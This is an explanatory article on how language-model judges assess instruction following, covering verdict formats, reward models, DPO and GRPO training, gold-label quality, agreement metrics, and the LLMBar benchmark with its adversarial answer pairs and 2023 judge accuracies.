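# How well language models judge instruction following, and what their errors do to preference training

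## How language models judge answers and how their verdicts train other models

A language model acts as a judge when it receives an instruction and one or more answers, and outputs a verdict on those answers. Developers use these verdicts to compare models and, increasingly, to train them, in which case the verdicts determine which answers the trained model becomes more likely to give. A judge can assess instruction following, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, define as the ability to parse an open-ended instruction correctly and keep to its requirements. This is narrower than overall quality, because an answer can be warm, thorough and well written and still not do what the user asked.

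Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks a chatbot for a notice saying that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday. The instruction sets three requirements:

- at most 40 words;
- the hours of the repair, 9 to 12;
- no apology.

One model returns a plain notice: "The lift is out of service on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Please use the stairs." Another returns a polished one: "Dear neighbours, a quick heads-up: our lift is getting some well-earned care this Tuesday from 9 to 12. We apologise for the inconvenience and warmly thank you for your patience!" The plain notice meets all three requirements. The polished one is short enough and gives the hours, but it breaks the third requirement by apologising. Many people skimming the two would pick the polished one, and model judges sometimes do the same.

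### The forms a verdict can take

In the simplest kind of verdict, the judge receives an instruction and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this pairwise comparison and distinguishes it from single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer. Either method can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against, which is useful for mathematics problems.

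Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, have the judge score answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9, while *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100. Whole numbers are coarse, so both methods use averages. Liu and colleagues weight each possible score by the probability the judge assigns it, so a judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 yields 7.4. The checklist method samples 25 scores from the judge and averages them.

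Four answers make six pairs and eight make 28, so comparing every pair soon takes many more calls to the judge than scoring, which takes one call per answer. But Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores can miss a subtle difference between two answers, and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices if the judge model changes. An overall score also leaves out the judge's reasons, so if the polished notice gets an 8, a reader can't tell from the number alone whether the judge noticed the apology.

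A yes or no for each requirement is more transparent. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, turn these verdicts into a score by taking the share of requirements that the answer meets:

$$r_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} j_k$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $n$ is the number of requirements, and $j_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets requirement $k$ and 0 if not. If the verdicts are correct, the plain notice scores 1 and the polished notice scores 2/3.

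Requirements need not count equally. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe a common version with weights:

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

The instruction is $x$, the answer is $o$, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the verdict $z_k$ is "true" and 0 otherwise. If the ban on apologies has weight 2 and the other requirements weight 1, the polished notice's reward drops from 2/3 to 1/2. A criterion can also describe a fault, such as "the notice blames a resident", and carry a negative weight. It then lowers the reward when it is true, and the denominator excludes it so that a faultless answer can still reach 1. The judge may check each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one call, and it may rate each from 0 to 10 instead of answering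 yes or no.

A ranking puts several answers in order. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists the usual ways to get one: sort the scores, combine the pairwise choices by voting or a tournament, or ask the judge for the whole order at once. If we add two more notices to the example, one that omits the hours and another that also apologises, the four notices score 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 with equal weights. The polished notice ties with the one that just omits the hours. A resident would surely mind the missing hours more, but only the weights can break the tie.

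### Prompted judges and reward models

A prompted judge is a general language model plus a prompt. Zeng and colleagues count each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. The prompt might instruct the model to give only a verdict, to reason before giving one, or to first write its own answer as a reference. Users can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

A reward model's criteria are stored in its weights. Developers usually take a language model and add a small linear layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. They then train it on preference pairs, each with two answers to one instruction and a label for the better one. Nobody writes out criteria such as "no apology", so the reward model has to learn them from the pairs. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores each answer independently and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise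 judge is given both answers together.

Some systems fall in between. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. These judges still write their verdicts as text, some after reasoning first. Their paper also calls reward models "LLM-judges", so the term alone does not show which kind of system a study tested.

Until 2023, most of the labels came from paid workers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its early instruction-following model, using a reward model that learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Some researchers had already used language models to label data for narrow aims such as harmlessness. Two papers in the spring of 2023 argued for using them much more widely.

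In May 2023, Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced crowdworkers with prompted models in *AlpacaFarm*. Labelling 1,000 outputs cost $6, about a fiftieth of the human price. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 66% of the time. To check whether simulated feedback favoured the same training methods as human feedback, the team ran eleven methods on both, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. A month later, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on their data, again about as often as people agreed with each other. They also valued the written explanations a judge can give. Both papers used human preference as the standard, which is looser than checking whether a response met the requirements in its instruction.

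Verdicts from language models have stayed cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which the judge's verdicts cost about $12 for 50 steps. The instructions had 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each on average.

### Training on preference pairs

Training on pairs needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

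The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the instruction $x$. On the right, $r$ is an answer's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the plain notice scores 2 and the polished one scores 1, the rater prefers the plain notice with probability 0.73. A score difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

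Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The added amount can vary from one instruction to the next, so a reward model trained this way need not produce scores that are comparable across instructions.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. With the scores above and the plain notice as the winner, the loss is 0.31. If the polished notice is labelled the winner instead, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the plain notice's.

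The older procedure then trains the policy, the model that writes answers, to earn a high score without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over instructions and the policy's own answers. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference.

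Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which the policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

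where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the instruction, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same instruction, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d(y_w) - d(y_l))\big)\big], \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

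The quantity $d(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over the preference pairs. At first $d$ is 0 for both answers, and the loss is 0.69. If training raises $d$ to 2 for the plain notice and lowers it to −3 for the polished one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the term inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the changes are larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

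The label records only that the plain notice won, not that the apology decided the verdict. The update acts on the whole text of both notices, including "Dear neighbours". If the label is reversed, the same update pushes the model away from following the instruction.

The checklist method shows how a judge's verdicts train a policy. A language model first writes a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions and gives every item an importance weight. The policy then samples two answers per instruction, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each answer on each item. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as a word limit, its result (0 or 100) is included in the average. If the plain notice gets 95 on all three items and the polished one gets 95, 95 and 20, equal weights give totals of 95 and 70, so the plain notice becomes the preferred answer in a preference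 pair. Only the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single item are used for DPO training, and a gap of 75 on the apology would probably qualify.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also tried the same 72B judge with one overall score per answer, again averaged over 25 samples. On InFoBench, a test of open-ended requirements, the starting model scored 78.1. Training on overall scores lowered this to 76.1, while training on checklist scores raised it to 84.1. Part of the gap may come from the programs, which the overall score lacked. The title slightly overstates the results, because training with Skywork, a well-regarded reward model, reached 82.0 on InFoBench and did far better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. However, Skywork made the policy worse on two other tests of instruction following.

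### Best-of-N and GRPO

A judge can improve a policy's answers without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the policy samples N answers to one instruction, and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest. Dubois and colleagues did this with a reward model and N = 1,024. If the four lift notices are the samples and the judge's verdicts are correct, the manager receives the plain one. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winning answers, which is called expert iteration.

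GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the whole group instead of only its winner. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of PPO, an established reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average reward as that estimate. The policy samples $G$ answers to a prompt, a judge or reward model gives each a reward, and answer $i$ gets the advantage

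$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $m$ is the average reward of the $G$ answers and $s$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The four notices, with rewards 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The plain notice gets +1.41, the notice with two faults gets −1.41, and the two in the middle get 0. So the polished notice gets no push in either direction, despite its apology, because it is exactly average for its group.

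DPO as described above uses labels that a judge gave before training began. In GRPO, the judge must grade new answers throughout training, which takes substantial computing power. Liu and colleagues used four machines to train the policy and another four to run their reasoning judges. Pairwise judging takes more computation still, because comparing every answer with every other makes the number of comparisons grow with the square of the group size. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested a shortcut that compares every answer with one randomly chosen member of the group, so that the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the group size.

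The form of the verdict also matters under this formula. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, note that such groups are common even when the verdicts are correct. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, and Zhang and colleagues found that rating each criterion from 0 to 10 reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight of their settings.

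Finer scores carry their own risk, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps. Four answers with scores of 7, 7, 7 and 7.1 get advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73, even if the extra 0.1 was chance. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training models to use software tools, gives this as a reason to prefer pass-or-fail items to open-ended scores. The arithmetic is right, but the force of the argument depends on how much a judge's scores vary when it repeats a judgment. When Zhang and colleagues repeated each judgment five times, 0-to-10 ratings were more repeatable than pass-or-fail verdicts in seven of eight settings. But each of their ratings covered a single criterion, and a score for a whole answer may well be less repeatable.

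Judging each criterion separately also changes what the policy writes. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, compares a reward that adds up separate verdicts on each criterion with a single score the judge gives for the whole list. By step 200, the answers trained on separate verdicts met 89.6% of the positive criteria, against 72.9% for the single score, and they grew to about twice the length. One explanation the report offers is that a judge giving a single score stops raising it once further criteria no longer change the overall impression, while separate verdicts still reward the policy for each further criterion it meets.

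## What makes a judge's verdict correct

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts that a test counts as correct. A gold label may record which answer raters liked, which is better overall, or which followed the instruction. On many pairs the same answer wins by all three criteria, but raters may like the polished lift notice even though it broke the instruction. Another notice might run to 43 words because it includes directions to the goods lift. It would break the 40-word limit, yet residents might well consider it the best notice overall.

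A label's meaning depends on what the raters were asked to decide. For AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues showed crowdworkers two outputs and asked which they preferred. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. They acknowledge that their measure combines accuracy, relevance and creativity. Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers for testing judges, to provide labels that record which answer followed the instruction.

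### The argument for objective labels

Their case for such labels has four premises:

1. Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. They agreed on 63% of MT-Bench pairs and 66% of AlpacaFarm pairs, where random choices would agree on 50%.
2. They disagree partly because their labels record personal taste.
3. A judge that matches such labels has therefore not been shown to detect instruction following.
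4. People agree far more often about which answer followed the instruction.

They conclude that a test of judges should consist of pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better.

The MT-Bench figure needs correcting because raters could also declare a tie, and with three possible verdicts, two raters choosing at random would agree 33% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues excluded ties, humans agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AlpacaFarm figure has no ties, but it measures how often one crowdworker agrees with the majority vote of three others, so it isn't directly comparable with either MT-Bench figure.

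Cohen's kappa puts agreement figures on a common scale by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If we treat all verdicts as equally common, MT-Bench comes to about 0.45 with ties and 0.62 without them, and AlpacaFarm to 0.32. LLMBar's figure of 94% agreement between two readers comes to 0.88. The contrast remains, although it is weaker for MT-Bench than in the raw percentages.

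Taste accounts for some of the disagreement. One AlpacaFarm instruction is to produce a single question that requires a yes or no answer. The two outputs are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the rater preferred the first. Both outputs follow the instruction, so a judge can match the rater's label only by luck or by sharing the rater's taste.

Some of the disagreement also arises because raters miss things. When an MT-Bench rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, and others may have found the explanation persuasive. Either way, the original vote was an unreliable record of which answer was better, let alone of which one followed the instruction.

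The step from noisy labels to an untested judge seems right to me in one respect especially: the easy pairs hide the problem.

 

GPT-4's agreement with raters rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in strength between the two models being compared widened. A much stronger model's answers tend to be more polished as well as better at following instructions, so a judge that scores only polish will also agree with people. Strong and weak judges also scored similarly on older test sets, but their scores differ on LLMBar.

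Preference labels can still validate a judge meant to predict what people prefer. That was Zheng and colleagues' goal, and it matters to a company whose users choose between chatbots. But Zeng and colleagues warn against treating a judge's agreement with those labels as evidence that it can assess instruction following. Developers who choose judges that way risk rewarding models that sound like good assistants but don't do the task.

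### Ambiguous instructions and the curators' own reading

Zeng and colleagues discarded many candidate pairs and rewrote others so that each remaining pair had an objective winner. One original instruction was "Invert the following sentence", with the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One output negated the sentence and the other swapped the trees and the snow. Since "invert" could mean several things, the curators changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and replaced the second output with "Covered with snow were the trees." The new pair has a clear winner, but a judge that labels training data also has to deal with ambiguous instructions like the original, which a user wrote.

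For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues similarly removed instructions with ambiguous or inconsistent requirements. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) makes the more basic objection that some items have no single correct label, because the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. Researchers usually merge several ratings into one label anyway. The paper reports that judges selected this way can perform as much as 34% worse than judges selected by the paper's alternative methods.

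A judge that overlooks an apology in a 40-word notice is unlikely to do better when the instruction is vague. Because LLMBar tests clear cases, a low score is more informative than a high one, since a judge could handle every clear case and still misread vague instructions.

Curators can also build their own reading of an instruction into the labels. In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for a nickname. One answer asks the user for an interesting fact first, and the other offers "Nickname". The curators preferred the answer that asks for a fact, reasoning that nobody would accept "Nickname" as a genuine nickname. A literal reader could object that only the other answer supplied one. The label depends on what the user would find useful, so it reflects some of the overall quality that the test was meant to exclude.

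To check that others read the pairs the same way, Zeng and colleagues gave 80 of them to co-authors who had not curated the set. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 18 of the 20 natural pairs and 57 of the 60 adversarial ones, in which the worse answer often looks better. This is good evidence that others share the curators' readings, but it is not conclusive. The co-authors presumably shared a definition of instruction following, so outside readers would have been a stronger check. Also, 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

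### Labels from programs

With a program to check responses, a curator doesn't have to judge each one. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test with 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword or an exact closing phrase.

Even these requirements have edge cases. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake", a model may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type will make an exact comparison fail. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose check also tries versions of the answer with the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and passes the answer if any version passes. This accepts the bolded sentence, but it may also accept an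 answer that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line makes the answer shorter. GPT-4 met every requirement on about 77% of prompts by the strict check and 79% by the loose one.

Programs that check responses err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, a person reviewed 100 program verdicts and disagreed with eight, all of them among the 47 fails. About one in six fails was therefore wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe the same pattern in programs that check mathematics answers. When these programs accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, the average falls to between 35% and 58%. Programs can also accept wrong answers. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

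Sometimes the test item is faulty. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found an IFEval prompt that required at least four "#" characters, although the checking program could count only the letters a to z. Another prompt required the model to avoid commas and also to repeat a sentence that contained them.

The larger limitation is that programs can reliably check only some instructions. A program can easily count the words in the lift notice, but a search for "9 to 12" would wrongly reject "from nine until noon", and a list of forbidden words would miss an apology in unexpected wording. Wen and colleagues point out that even "10 titles, each no more than 8 words" is difficult to check, because the program must first find the titles. A newer test, IFBench, has 58 types of requirement, but *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction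 Following* (2026) still uses a model to evaluate requirements that code cannot check. A program that reads only the final text also cannot check whether a model obeyed an instruction to read each file individually, an example from *The Compliance Gap* (2026).

### Labels from trained annotators

People can check requirements that programs can't. For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues used existing programs where they had them and had 22 annotators, who had all passed an exam, check the rest. Two annotators judged each answer independently, one requirement at a time. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the remaining cases. In the first round, the annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. Kappa is much lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because most requirements are met and annotators usually answer "met".

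The team then turned these verdicts into preferences. One answer beats another only if it meets every requirement that the other meets and at least one more, a relation called Pareto dominance. This rule avoids having to choose weights for the requirements, but it can't rank every pair. The plain lift notice beats the polished one, but neither the polished notice nor the one that omits the hours beats the other, because each meets a requirement that the other fails.

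Two annotators checked every preference. They removed cases where both answers broke the same requirement but one broke it less badly, and cases where the losing answer was better written. The test kept only the preferences that both approved, 71.2% of the total. In this round, annotators agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

The rise in kappa from 0.67 to 0.87 overstates how much agreement improved. Annotators in the second round could see the earlier verdicts and reasons, so their judgments were not independent. The mix of cases also seems to have changed. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 0.76 in the first round and 0.62 in the second. With chance agreement at 0.62, the first round's 92% agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.79.

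### Labels from other models

*IF-RewardBench* cost about $15,000 to build and has 842 instructions. Models can produce labels more cheaply, and Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, used them to label 3,486 verdicts on single requirements. Their procedure has three stages:

1. Four models judge each answer against its whole checklist. The procedure discards every requirement on which they all agree.
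2. The same four models judge each disputed requirement separately and give reasons. If they now agree, their verdict becomes a gold label in the easy set.
3. Two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and arbitrate the remaining disputes. If both reach the same verdict, it becomes a gold label in the hard set. Otherwise the procedure discards the case.

The team developed this procedure on 506 cases that people had labelled. Where the four models agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. On disputed cases, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, and arbitration raised this to 85.4%. In a final check, two people labelled 160 items from the finished test and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The model-made labels matched theirs on 85.0% of the items, with a kappa of 0.702.

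Whether labels like these can test other models depends less on the 15% of mismatches than on which judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 85% of the gold labels are right. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels, will match 81.5% of them. A judge that is right only 85% of the time but makes exactly the same mistakes as the labels will match them all, and so score higher than the more accurate judge.

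*RubricEval* has this problem, because o3 helped to label the hard set and also has the highest score on it. The four models from the first stage are instead at a disadvantage, because a case reaches the hard set only if they disagree, which means at least one of them is wrong on every item. The first stage also discards cases on which all four agree, so the test omits any fault that they all miss.

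Using more models does not necessarily solve this. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used models to look for wrong labels in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preference pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 191 labels as wrong. At least two of three models confirmed 118 of these errors, and all three confirmed only 38, so the count depends heavily on how many models must agree. Even when all the models agree, they may share a preference that people lack. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of models that judge other models' verdicts, lists shared biases among the unsolved problems.

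Programs can help find errors that models share, at least on requirements that programs can check. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) scored answers with both programs and GPT-4o. With five requirements per prompt, 57.4% of answers met them all according to the programs, compared with 81.5% according to GPT-4o. The programs may have wrongly rejected some answers, but this probably doesn't explain most of the gap. If several models are this lenient, gold labels based on their agreement will mark some failing answers as correct. Model-made labels are therefore useful for comparing judges that did not help make them, provided that people or programs check a sample, but they are poor evidence that models as a group judge correctly.

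### Scoring a judge against the labels

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold labels. It works well for pairs, where a judge that guesses gets 50%. It can mislead when a judge checks single requirements, because most of them are met. In *IF-RewardBench*, 74.6% of requirements are met, so a judge that always answers "met" is 74.6% accurate but detects no failures.

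Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the judge's accuracy on requirements that were met and its accuracy on requirements that were not. A judge that always answers "met" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%.

The F1 score on failed requirements measures how well a judge finds failures. It combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports:

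$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of failures the judge correctly reports, $b$ the number of false rejections and $c$ the number of false acceptances. A judge that finds half of the 254 failures and wrongly rejects 75 of the 746 requirements that were met has $a = 127$, $b = 75$ and $c = 127$, so its F1 is 0.56. The table compares this judge with two that never read the answer.

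| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | F1 on failed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 74.6% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Finds half the failures | 79.8% | 70% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The judge that finds half the failures is only five points more accurate than the one that finds none, but the difference is much larger on the other measures. F1 can also be computed for requirements that were met, but a high value there means little, because the judge that always answers "met" scores 0.85. People also fall short of a perfect 1 on failed requirements. When Wen and colleagues had new annotators repeat the task, the annotators' F1 on those requirements was 0.744.

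For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of answers that the judge puts in the correct order, subtracts those it puts in the wrong order, and divides by the number of pairs. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a reversed one gives −1. The version called tau-b allows for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_j)(C + D + T_g)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs the judge puts in the correct order, $D$ is the number it puts in the wrong order, $T_j$ is the number tied only in the judge's ranking, and $T_g$ is the number tied only in the gold ranking.

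The four lift notices make six pairs. The gold ranking puts the plain notice first and the notice with two faults last, with the other two tied in between. A judge that checks the hours but overlooks every apology orders three pairs correctly and reverses none. Of the remaining three pairs, it ties two that should be separated and ranks one notice above the other in the pair that should be tied. Its tau-b is $3/\sqrt{5 \times 4}$, or 0.67.

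A judge might rank the polished notice first, then the plain one, then the one without the hours, and the notice with two faults last. It gets four pairs right and one wrong, so its tau-b is $3/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or 0.55. In best-of-N, the manager would get the polished notice, which has the apology, and the four correct pairs would not help. In GRPO they would help somewhat, because the order of the whole group affects the training.

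## Choosing between two answers when the worse one looks better

LLMBar has 100 natural and 319 adversarial pairs of answers, and only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. Zeng and colleagues took the natural pairs from two collections of preference data, AlpacaFarm and LLMEval². In one pair, the user wants an imaginative prediction of what will happen when a chicken walks into a library. One answer has the chicken exploring the shelves for new books. In the other, people find the chicken disruptive and may ask it to leave, which is plausible but not imaginative.

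In ordinary pairs of answers, the better-written one often follows the instructions better too, so Zeng and colleagues built the adversarial pairs to separate writing quality from instruction following, as the two lift notices do.

### Four ways to make a misleading answer

Each adversarial pair needs a correct answer and a wrong one good enough that a judge might choose it. The curators took the instructions from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, three public collections used to train chatbots, and made the wrong answers in four ways.

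The largest group, 134 pairs, uses good answers to the wrong question. Zeng and colleagues call this the neighbour method:

1. Take an instruction $I$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, to measure how similar $I$ is to every other instruction in the collection.
3. Pick the most similar instruction whose similarity is still below a threshold $\epsilon$:

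$$I' = \arg\max_{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon} \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

4. Have a weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, answer $I$.
5. Take the collection's own answer to $I'$, which came from a stronger writer: a better OpenAI model in Alpaca, a person in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT in ShareGPT.
6. Present both as answers to $I$.

Without the threshold, the search could return a paraphrase of $I$, which would make the supposedly wrong answer right. The wrong answer is likely to read better because a strong writer produces it, while a weak writer produces the correct one.

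One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. Its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. LLaMA answered the original instruction with "144", which the curators corrected to "96". The misleading answer explains the general method in two sentences and ends with the formula $6s^2$, but never gives the number the user wanted. Its explanation is also muddled, because it describes multiplying the side by itself twice, which would give the volume.

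For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the misleading answer explains "bigger fish to fry" well. GPT-4 usually just swapped a phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than the first group.

For 47 pairs, GPT-4 received the original instruction and wrote an answer that was meant to look right without being helpful. The curators discarded most of its attempts because they were either correct or obviously wrong. Some of the pairs they kept are still debatable. One instruction asks for a sentence that reflects the order of the numbers 1 to 8. The answer labelled correct lists the numbers and adds that someone counted them in ascending order. The answer labelled wrong describes a sequence that runs from the smallest number to the largest, which arguably also does what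 the user asked.

The curators wrote the last 46 pairs by hand. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer is a single sentence about an independence referendum. The other answer is a long paragraph on Catalonia's location, culture and independence movement that never mentions the vote.

The curators then filtered all the candidate pairs except the handwritten ones. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. If most verdicts were correct, the curators discarded the pair as too easy. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed faulty ones.

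### How judges scored in 2023

Zeng and colleagues showed each judge every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged its accuracy. The combined prompt in the table adds three kinds of guidance to the plain one.

| Model | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
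| Llama 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

Even with the combined prompt, GPT-4 scored 12 points below the 95% rate at which two experts agreed with each other on adversarial pairs. That comparison slightly understates GPT-4's gap with a single expert. If the labels are right and the experts' mistakes were unrelated, each expert was correct about 97% of the time.

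ChatGPT scored 32%, so it chose the misleading answer about two times in three. The filter caused much of this, because it kept most candidates only if at least half of ChatGPT's verdicts on them were wrong. But Llama 2 wasn't used in the filter and did equally badly, which suggests that the same features mislead both models.

The filter makes these pairs harder than ordinary ones for any judge that shares some of ChatGPT's weaknesses, so GPT-4's score of 73.1% doesn't show how often it would mislabel everyday training data. The natural pairs are a better guide to that, although the curators removed the ambiguous cases. The filter may also have discarded pairs that would fool GPT-4 but not ChatGPT.

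Three older models trained on preference data did no better than ChatGPT on the adversarial pairs. The AlpacaFarm reward model trained on labels from people scored 38.0%, and the one trained on labels from language models scored 31.1%. SteamSHP, a model trained to choose between two answers, also scored 31.1%. All three scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. The models scored between 63.5% and 70% on the natural pairs, so they had learned something about good answers, but it often led them to choose the wrong answer when that answer was more polished.

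### What each change to the prompt added

The plain prompt asks which output is better for the instruction and allows no explanation. Zeng and colleagues tried several additions.

The Rules prompt instructs the judge to consider first whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, level of detail and other qualities. It also instructs the judge that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for, and to ignore the order of the answers. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%, most of the total gain, without extra calls to the model.

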